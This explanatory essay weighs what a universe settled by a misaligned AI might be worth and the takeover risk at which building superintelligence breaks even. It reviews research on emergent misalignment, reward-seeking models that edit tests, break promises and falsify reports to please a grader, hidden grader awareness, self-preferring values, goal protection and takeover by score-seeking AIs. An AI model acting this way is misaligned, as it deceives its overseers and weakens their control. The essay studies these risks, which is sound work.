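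For someone who cares mainly that human life and culture continue, M is about zero if the takeover kills everyone, however happy the AIs are. This person may also think that a second galaxy of human culture adds little to the first, so R is close to A. If R is 0.95, p* is 5%, far lower than on the total view. But the reserve that an AI might leave for people, which is negligible on the total view, could be worth a lot on this one. If M were 0.5 because people usually survived with their culture intact, p* would double to 10%.

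A few philosophers think the world would be better without humans. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and hopes that people will die out by choosing not to have children. Even apart from the killing, he would have little reason to welcome an AI takeover. He wants a world without beings that can suffer, and an AI that filled the galaxies with feeling machines would create far more of them than it had removed.

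Contractualism rules out the trade in a different way. It holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this to human extinction and finds it wrong when it harms existing people against their will. The people the AI would kill have an obvious complaint, whereas AIs that never come into existence have none, so it doesn't matter how many there might have been or how happy they would have been.

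This differs from saying that M is zero. Someone could think the AI's universe would be magnificent and still deny that anyone may sacrifice eight billion people to bring it about. They may also think that tortured minds count against building superintelligence, even though happy ones can't count in favor of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's universe is as good as the good AI future, a 1% chance that it is five times as bad as that future is good, and an 89% chance that it is worth nothing. M would normally be 0.05. If the good outcome can't count, M is −0.05, and with R at 0.5 the threshold falls from about 53% to 48%.

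People who hold such views still need some limit on risk. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a chance of death, but driving a car also puts other people at risk, and a ban on imposing any risk would forbid both. To set the limit, they have to ask what risk the people exposed to it could reasonably be expected to accept. An estimate of how happy the AIs would be can't help them answer that.

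## What existing AI systems show

Knowing what a misaligned AI would want, and whether it or the minds it created could be moral patients, would narrow the plausible range for M. Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence that has taken control, but they can experiment on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Companies train these models to predict enormous amounts of human text, then train them further to be useful.

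There are three competing views on what the AI might want. Its goals could be alien, like Soares's squiggles, which would put M near zero. They could be humanlike but flawed, so that the AI fills some galaxies with things people would recognize as good and wastes or spoils the rest. Or the AI could have picked up human malice from its training and want to dominate or hurt others.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

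If a model answered questions about its values at random, we could learn nothing from its answers about any of these pictures. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices were consistent with one another. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which event each model would prefer. The models could answer only A or B, and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders in case the order affected the answer.

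Next they looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the value of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, around a mean μ and with variance σ². The chance of preferring outcome x to outcome y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean one unit higher than y and both variances are 0.5, for example, a model should choose x about 84% of the time.

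This formula predicted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, whereas random choices would form such a cycle 25% of the time. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its outcomes. In more than 60% of their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option that their other choices ranked highest.

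Large models also had similar values to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much the same text. This somewhat supports Barnett's claim that AIs will pick up preferences from human writing, since goals as arbitrary as wanting squiggles would be unlikely to match. But the values that models share can still differ from people's. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If someone asks it outright, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

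Putting AIs ahead of people would be dangerous for everyone alive during a takeover, but it wouldn't necessarily lower M. On the total view, an AI that cared about the wellbeing of AIs might create a very good universe, provided that AIs can have wellbeing. The shape of the preferences could matter more. The value that models gave to N lives, or N units of some other good, usually followed the curve

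a × ln(N) + b

so that each doubling of N added the same amount. Nobody knows whether this would hold on a cosmic scale. If it did, and b were zero, an AI would value 10⁴⁵ good lives only 4.5 times as much as 10¹⁰. After filling a planet or two with happy people, it would have little reason to do the same with the other galaxies, and would probably use them for something else.

The models faced no consequences for these one-letter answers to imaginary choices. The answers may also reflect the character that developers train a chatbot to play. Developers can change the answers, too. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations it hadn't seen in training. Later training that isn't meant to affect a model's values could presumably also change its answers.

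### Narrow training that produces malice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that teaching a model one bad habit could make it behave badly in general. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts how they gave a model extra training on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. It could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", although the models haven't taken control of anything.

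Other researchers got the same effect by finetuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. One experiment produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change the usual finetuning method can make.

One explanation is that a model learns from human writing what malicious people are like. When it is then trained to give bad advice, it may be easier to become that sort of character than to learn one isolated habit. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The bad behavior was broad, but some questions drew much worse answers than others. The researchers could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the training seems to have built on something already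 in the model. They also varied the training schedule, but found no version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

This can happen even when nobody chooses bad examples on purpose. Models often find ways to cheat on their training tasks, such as editing the tests that check their code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rewarding open cheating makes models behave worse on unrelated prompts. Developers can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by telling the model during training that it should cheat, so that cheating no longer goes against its instructions.

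Malice matters most for suffering because a malicious AI has a reason to create minds that suffer. An alien AI that makes squiggles has no such reason, and one with flawed human values would do it only by mistake or as a side effect. The table uses the same invented economy as before to show how small a chance of malice could still matter. A universe settled by an alien AI is worth 0, one settled by a flawed but humanlike AI that devotes 1% of its resources to good lives is worth 0.1, and one settled by a malicious AI that devotes everything to the worst possible lives is worth −50. The chance of a humanlike AI is 30% throughout, and the alien AI accounts for the remaining probability.

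| Chance of malice | M, if A = 1 | p* if R = 0 | p* if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | none, always build | 52% |
| 0.1% | −0.02 | 98% | 49% |
| 1% | −0.47 | 68% | 34% |
| 5% | −2.47 | 29% | 14% |

A chance of malice above about one in 1,700 is enough to outweigh all the good the humanlike AI might do. But the value of −50 applies to an AI that wants as much agony as possible, and giving hostile answers in a chat window is very different from wanting that. Most human malice is about power, revenge or contempt. An AI that wanted to dominate people might be satisfied with the few billion people who already existed. If it spent only a thousandth of its resources on cruelty, its universe would be worth −0.05, and a 1% chance of that would hardly change M.

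### Models that learn to please their grader

Companies are doing more of their training by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. This could give a model goals that have little to do with human writing, such as getting a high score for its own sake.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward seeking from cheating, which many people confuse with it. An AI playing a boat-racing game may cheat by spinning in circles because that happens to earn a high score, but it isn't seeking reward if it has no concept of reward. Another model might notice that it could fake its test results and decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward, even though it does what its designers hoped.

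As long as the grader rewards honesty, the second model looks like an honest one. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts in which, for instance, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward. The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, although it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

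They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots more often followed the grader over users, leadership or an invented European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between snapshots.

The most striking experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task.

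| How often the model broke its promise | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| It believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late snapshot was either more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it predicted would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat also followed the grader more than the original models did. On one choice of coding style, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

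The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and may not hold for others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the fake documents may not have worked as well on it, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

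### When reward-seeking should spread

A theory of how training spreads traits would help to explain why one model became a reward-seeker and another didn't. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait after one round of selection is

Cov(w, z) / w̄

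where z is the trait, w is success, w̄ is average success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to succeed more. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts, and those succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The covariance is 0.025 and average success is 0.55, so the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises by about 4.5 percentage points. After ten rounds like this it would be about 86%.

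The equation doesn't require the trait to cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* ran a simple simulation that rewarded actions only for their quality, but included an irrelevant trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait to begin with, it never appeared. So a superintelligence might end up with some values, kind or cruel, that nobody rewarded, because they accompanied something useful.

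*Physics of RL* uses another simplified model to examine when reward-seeking would become dominant. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a trick that works on one kind may be useless on the next. In the model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough variety it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as more direct skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many tasks and isn't a form of reward-seeking, so varied training should favor ordinary general skills as well.

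In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and they have tested it on several training setups. Such measurements could help settle whether varied training favors reward-seeking. If it does, that would be bad news for people who hope AIs will have humanlike values, because developers have good commercial reasons to train on as many kinds of tasks as they can.

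### What a reward-seeker would do with a universe

No experiment shows what a superintelligence that wanted only reward would do after taking control, so any answer is an inference. The answer depends largely on which reward it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that want a high score for the current piece of work, or even for a single action, from AIs that want to keep influencing how future systems behave. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that many of these AIs would be easy to satisfy, since people could give them the score they want. They might still take over if they became powerful enough, because controlling the grader is more reliable than trusting people to keep giving them high scores.

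An AI that cared only about its current score might never leave Earth once the score was safe, and the universe would stay empty. An AI that wanted as much reward as possible for all time would behave more like a squiggle-maker. It could use every galaxy to store a larger number or to protect the computer that stored it. In both cases M would be about zero unless the machinery could suffer or feel pleasure.

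An AI that wanted approval could be worse. The simplest way to get unlimited approval is to build programs that approve of everything, which would be harmless. But if the AI had learned that approval must come from people, it might fill galaxies with crude copies of human judges. This near miss could create suffering on a vast scale.

The desire for reward might also not last. Once nobody is training the AI, it may be unclear what seeking reward means. Redwood Research suggests that the AI might then reflect on what to pursue, with unpredictable results. If a few copies developed ambitious long-term goals, they would have a reason to recruit the others, and copies that cared only about today's score would have little reason to resist. Those score-seeking copies could also be bribed with a high score, so control of the galaxies might go to any person or AI that offered one. A reward-seeking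 AI could therefore start a takeover without determining how valuable the universe becomes.

### Whether an AI could be a moral patient

Scientists disagree about what makes a brain conscious, but many of their theories involve features that researchers can look for in a machine. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious if it enters a limited space from which the brain broadcasts it to many specialized parts. In higher-order theories, a state is conscious if the mind represents itself as being in that state. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long turned several theories into a checklist. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the features on the list.

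This approach can apply to an AI of any design, so it is more useful for estimating M than any test of a particular chatbot. But we can't use it to determine which theory is correct. It also assumes that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. People who think that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences may care more about the consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found than about the checklist.

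Asking a model whether it has feelings is a poor test. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards it chose itself. The model answered questions, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas, and scored each answer from 0 to 9 without any instructions on what to reward. Before the training, it always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. Afterwards, many versions claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering. Some had just started to say yes to everything, which Zhong tried to correct for. Zhong calls this a toy project and doubts that so small a model is a moral patient. Still, if 600 steps of training can reverse a model's answer, both the original denial and the later claim are weak evidence.

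A better test compares what a model reports with what is happening inside it. In 2025 Anthropic inserted patterns representing particular concepts into its models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. So models can sometimes report their internal states, though noticing a state isn't the same as feeling it. They also leave things out. Højmark and colleagues cite a later Anthropic finding that in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader. The prompts in those episodes hadn't mentioned grading, and the model never brought it up.

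Developers have started to assess their models' welfare directly. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 found that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks when it had a choice. This is evidence about the model's preferences, but reward-seeking makes it harder to interpret. A model that had learned to please graders might say it was content, or act as if it were, because it expected its developer to reward that. Researchers could use the method with two sets of fake documents to help check for this, teaching one copy of a model that graders reward claims of suffering and another that graders punish them, then seeing whether the copies' claims differed.

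Even a definite answer about today's models wouldn't determine M, because a superintelligence would design most of the minds in its universe and could choose whether to make them conscious.

### From today's models to a superintelligence in control

The models in these experiments were under human supervision, and most had been trained to be pleasant to talk to. A misaligned superintelligence would probably have had far more reinforcement learning, would no longer have to please anyone, and could rewrite its own goals. The evidence for humanlike values therefore comes mainly from models shaped by a kind of training that may have less influence on a superintelligence.

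There is a little evidence on whether a misaligned AI's values would stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and larger models were more opposed to reversals of the preferences they held most strongly. A superintelligence with the same attitude would try to protect its goals, as Yudkowsky expects any competent agent to do. But Redwood Research observes that long chains of reasoning seem to give current models strange inclinations. An AI that ruled the universe would have billions of years to think, so its values might change anyway.

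Zhong's toy project is probably the closest anyone has come to watching a model revise itself. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. Yet some of the resulting models expressed bliss or love for the universe, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. If a superintelligence were similarly unstable, its values at takeover would be a poor guide to what it eventually did with the galaxies.

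A misaligned AI settling the universe would surely be more careful than a small chatbot, but it might revise itself many times. If each revision had a 1% chance of losing whatever was good in its goals, the good part would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 revisions. An AI that valued that part would work hard to lower that risk, but a reward-seeker that had merely kept some kindness from its early training on human text would have no particular reason to.

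## The numbers people have put on it

A few people have estimated the value of a universe settled by misaligned AI, mostly in online discussions and usually with an apology. Converting an estimate into a break-even probability shows what it commits someone to and whether it fits their other beliefs, but doesn't make it more reliable. Nobody has observed such a universe, and most of these guesses come from a small circle of people who read one another's work.

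The conversions need added assumptions, usually about R, because few of these people said what permanent restraint would be worth.

### Soares's seven outcomes

When Soares compared the futures that humans, aliens and misaligned AI would create, his collaborator Rob Bensinger asked him to assign probabilities to seven outcomes. The table defines the outcomes and gives Soares's odds for a future in which humans never build superintelligence. The values in the last column are illustrative, not Soares's, and use Greenblatt's guess that the worst states are about five times as bad as the best ones are good.

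| Outcome | Definition | Odds without superintelligence | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1 | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the universe with glorious, merely human civilizations | 5 | 0.5 |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 7 | 0.1 |
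| Conscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 0.01 |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 14 | 0 |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 | −1 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | −5 |

The odds add up to 33, so each unit is a probability of about 3%. Multiplying the odds by the values gives

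R = (1 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.01 + 14 × 0 − 1 × 1) / 33 ≈ 0.10

Soares was highly confident that misaligned AI would lead to Unconscious Meh, which puts M at about zero. If we also assume that the good AI future would certainly be a Strong Utopia, A is 1 and p* is about 90%. He suspects that value drops steeply from one kind of future to the next, so 0.5 may be too generous for a Weak Utopia. If a Weak Utopia is worth only 0.01 and everything below it is close to zero, R falls to about 0.03 and p* rises to 97%. Nearly all of R then comes from the one chance in 33 of a Strong Utopia.

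Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower humans without superintelligence, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. His R therefore depends heavily on what aliens want, whereas the definition of R used so far assumes that no aliens arrive. He finds it plausible that humans would do much better than random aliens. If so, removing the aliens from his estimate would raise R and lower the threshold.

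One reader, surprised by how sure Soares was about misaligned AI, gave 10% to Conscious Meh, 60% to Unconscious Meh and 30% to Weak Dystopia. The reader argued that training an AI to predict humans gives it a target close to human concerns but not quite right. The threshold these odds imply depends on how bad a Weak Dystopia is, and that category ranges from slightly worse than an empty universe to almost as bad as possible. The table keeps Soares's odds for R and varies only the value of a Weak Dystopia.

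| Value of a Weak Dystopia | p* if takeover always leads to Unconscious Meh | p* on the reader's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 87% | 85% |
| −1 | 90% | 69% |
| −4 | 99% | 45% |

The middle column rises because restraint has a 3% chance of ending in a Weak Dystopia, while takeover has none in this simplified version of Soares's view. If takeover had the same 3% chance, the 99% in the bottom row would drop to 89%.

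The reader added that they would have split the probability more evenly between Unconscious Meh and Weak Dystopia if they had ignored other people's views. With 45% on each and a Weak Dystopia worth −1, p* is 62% instead of 69%, so deference raised this person's threshold by about seven points. Other published estimates may reflect just as much undisclosed deference.

Rounding can hide a larger disagreement, because two people who both write "about 0" could have very different thresholds. In Soares's odds, "about 0" covers any probability above zero and below 0.5%. On the values in the first table, a 0.4% chance of a Strong Dystopia after a takeover would lower M by only 0.02. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the same chance lowers M by 2. If the rest of M is zero and restraint leaves the universe empty, that lowers p* from 100% to 33%.

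### Greenblatt's fractions and Dai's negative estimate

In 2024 Greenblatt compared the value of a universe under human control, and of one under AI control, with the value of one he controlled himself. He guessed that human control "only loses like 1/3 of the value". He liked AI values less, "such that it's more like 1/9 of the value". Both guesses leave out trade with other civilizations, and he said he was incredibly unconfident in them.

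It isn't clear what the ninth is a fraction of, or whether it is the share lost or the share kept. The table sets the value of a universe under Greenblatt's control to 1.

| Reading | A | M | M as a share of A | p* if R is half of A | p* if R is 90% of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep two thirds, AI keeps a ninth | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 60% | 12% |
| AI keeps a ninth of what humans would | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 56% | 11% |
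| Humans keep one third, AI keeps a ninth | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 75% | 15% |
| Humans lose a third, AI loses a ninth | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.33 | none, always build | none, always build |

The last reading fits the grammar best, but it implies that AI control is better than human control, the opposite of what he was arguing. The third is right only if he wrote "loses" when he meant "keeps". The first seems the most natural. The choice among the first three matters much less than the value of R, which he didn't give.

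Greenblatt's guess that trade supplies half of M raises the threshold a little. On the first reading, trade would raise M from one ninth to two ninths. If trade also adds one ninth to A, M becomes 29% of A, and p* is 70% when R is half of A.

If restraint leaves the galaxies empty, the first three readings also imply that building is the better bet at any risk of takeover. But Greenblatt thinks aliens might settle the galaxies if we don't, so he considers AI control somewhat worse than Earth never producing a spacefaring civilization, though much better than nobody ever using the galaxies. Suppose the chance of aliens makes restraint worth 0.2 of A. On the first reading, p* is then 0.8 / 0.83, or 96%, so restraint is the better bet only if the risk of takeover is higher than that.

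Dai's best guess, given in reply to Greenblatt and also very uncertain, was that misaligned AI controlling the universe has negative expected value, partly because Dai gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics. Dai didn't say how negative. Any negative M puts p* below 100% if restraint leaves the universe empty, and below 50% if R is half of A, but we can't be more precise without inventing a magnitude. If Dai's M were as far below zero as Greenblatt's is above it on the first reading, p* would be 43% with R at half of A, compared with Greenblatt's 60%. With R at zero, M would have to be −1 to bring p* down to 50%.

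### Two people's credences about suffering

Tomasik's estimate looks more precise than Dai's but is harder to use. In a table of his beliefs on the website Reducing Suffering, he gives a 52% probability that "human-controlled AGI in expectation would result in less suffering than uncontrolled". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can. Tomasik describes most of the numbers in the table as quick intuitive guesses. Vinding cites the 52% estimate in *Thoughts on AI pause* to support his doubts about human control.

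An earlier version of Tomasik's table had 65%, for a slightly different statement about what he would believe after ten more years of thought. We know this because Pablo Stafforini copied the table for *My beliefs*. Stafforini deleted Tomasik's answers, sorted the rows alphabetically, and filled in all his own probabilities before looking at the originals. This makes the two sets of answers more independent than most, though the two friends had presumably discussed some of the questions.

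Stafforini gave 5% on this question and kept that figure in *My beliefs, updated*, with "highish" confidence. Stafforini expects uncontrolled AI to produce no suffering because it will probably produce nothing that can feel, and expects human control to lead to some suffering and much more happiness. Stafforini weighs suffering and happiness equally and so favors human control, although the two numbers alone would suggest the opposite. These views imply an M of about zero and a positive A, so p* is 100% if restraint leaves the universe empty and 50% if R is half of A.

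Tomasik gives a 72% probability that human-inspired space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. He describes his altruistic values as a parliament in which preventing extreme suffering has 90% of the seats. If colonization turns out as he expects, A is negative by most of those values, and they would favor restraint if restraint left space empty. So Stafforini, who is almost certain that human control would mean more suffering, has a stronger reason than Tomasik to gamble on advanced AI.

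The 52% isn't enough to calculate a break-even probability. It measures Tomasik's confidence about which future contains less suffering, but the formula requires the size of that difference and the amount of happiness in each future. Someone could be 52% sure that human control is slightly better and still think it much worse on average, if the remaining 48% included something terrible.

### Gambles people would accept or refuse

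Other people have stated a risk they would accept, so we can work backwards from p* to how they must value restraint or takeover. The simplest example is Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of up to 2%. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) repeats his original wording, that he would accept that risk "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions".

With A at 1, a 2% threshold fits any of these combinations:

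| If we assume | then a 2% threshold implies |
|---|---|
| M = 0 | R = 0.98 |
| M = 0.5 | R = 0.99 |
| R = 0 | M = −49 |

The first is the closest to what he seems to have in mind, a world that is already worth a lot and would gain something from the answers. But it is hard to reconcile with his estimate that the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or climate change, is well above 2%. If that chance is 10%, such a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, and an aligned superintelligence would prevent it, then R could be at most 0.9. With M at zero, the threshold would then be at least 10%.

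These estimates are consistent if the bargain's only benefit is knowledge. Aaronson's threshold for a superintelligence that also protected people would then be higher than 2%, perhaps several times higher. He also isn't sure that M is zero. He writes that he doesn't yet know which side he would be on in a war between humans and an alien intelligence.

Some readers took Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter as his estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. He replied with a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with extreme caution. If 2% really were the highest risk he would accept overall, he would be almost indifferent about going ahead.

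In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), William MacAskill imagines a "common-sense eutopia" with a very large and very happy population, no war, complete scientific knowledge, and an Earth restored to a natural paradise. This society never leaves the Solar System and ends in about five billion years. On the total view, its value rounds to that of an empty universe. Yet MacAskill thinks it would be wild to exchange it for a gamble with a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society across all the stars and extinction otherwise.

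The second gamble is more useful because its odds are less extreme. It offers a 10% chance of a common-sense eutopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If value grew in proportion to size, A would be 20, R would be 1 and M would be 0. p* would then be 95%, which is above the 90% risk of extinction, so the gamble would be worth taking. MacAskill finds that choice problematic. Someone who refuses the gamble must think that R is more than a tenth of A, even though the eutopia would be 20 times the size.

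Anyone who shares this reaction should be wary of setting R to zero whenever people stay near Earth. MacAskill doesn't offer a theory to replace the total view, and says that views on which extra people add less and less value also have serious problems. He treats M much as Soares does. His *Better Futures*, published by Forethought, groups takeover by misaligned AI with extinction as a future worth roughly nothing. But in the symposium he also says that almost nobody works on the goal of getting a misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future, even if it kills everyone. That goal would make little sense if M were certain to be zero whatever anyone did.

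A commenter using the categories from Soares's essay said they might refuse an even chance of Strong Utopia or Strong Dystopia, the worst outcome, but would maybe accept a 90% chance of the utopia and a 10% chance of the dystopia. If refusing means an empty universe, p* lies between 10% and 50%, and the Strong Dystopia is between one and nine times as bad as the Strong Utopia is good. Greenblatt's factor of five is within that range and gives a p* of 17%.

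### A vote and a survey

In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with limited resources, held a debate week on extinction and the quality of the future. Users voted on the statement, given in *Discussion Thread*, that at the margin, work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better than work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". *Announcing* explained beforehand that users could place their avatars anywhere on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and attach a comment.

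We can't derive a break-even probability from the avatars' positions, because the question was where one more talented person or donor would do the most good. That depends on whether anyone can change the outcome as well as on what the outcome is worth. One user agreed with the statement mostly because they thought the chances of improving the future were poor. Another doubted that anyone could reliably choose the values of a superintelligence. Others thought the far future would be bad on average, in which case preventing extinction might do harm.

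The definition of "our" caused even more trouble. A footnote defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, because digital minds might matter morally. One user ignored the footnote because, under it, a takeover that killed every human wouldn't count as extinction. Another accepted it and concluded that work on AI risk was almost entirely about the value of futures where "we" survive. The two voted opposite ways, though they may have had the same p and the same M.

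The organizers considered counting a takeover as extinction only if the AI wasn't conscious or morally valuable. A user objected that people would then have to decide what is valuable before they could say what had gone extinct, and asked what to do about an AI with a small amount of moral value in one of its parts. The formula for p* avoids this problem because every takeover counts toward p and the disagreement about value goes into M.

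The same ambiguity led symposium participants to very different estimates. One put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct this century at much less than 1%, reasoning that some AI would almost certainly survive any catastrophe that AI caused. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for passing a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, gave about 90% on the current path. He doubts that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so he would consider the destruction of the biosphere by a misaligned superintelligence to be extinction in the sense that matters.

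Colbourn puts the probability of an AI takeover, p, at about 0.9 and the value of the AI's universe, M, at about zero. On those numbers, permanent restraint is better than building only if R is more than a tenth of A. This threshold doesn't apply to a temporary moratorium. Someone who thought a takeover was just as likely, but that the AI's universe would be worth half as much as ours, would choose permanent restraint only if R were more than 0.55 of A.

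*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a more recent survey with a clearer question about risk. At a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, Kestin and Soares asked people the same questions before and after a talk, a conversation and audience questions. They asked how likely unimpeded AI development was to lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, how confident people were, and how high a priority the problem should be. They didn't ask what the AI would do afterwards. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk after the event was 70%.

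These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and had just heard the case for alarm, so their median is a poor guide to what the public thinks. It also estimates only p, not M. If we treat the 70% as the chance of takeover and set A at 1, restraint is better when M is below −0.43 if R is zero, or below 0.29 if R is 0.5. Someone at the median who accepted the first reading of Greenblatt's guess, with M at 0.17, should choose restraint if humans could do half as well without superintelligence. On the total view, the same person should choose to build superintelligence if restraint would leave the galaxies empty.
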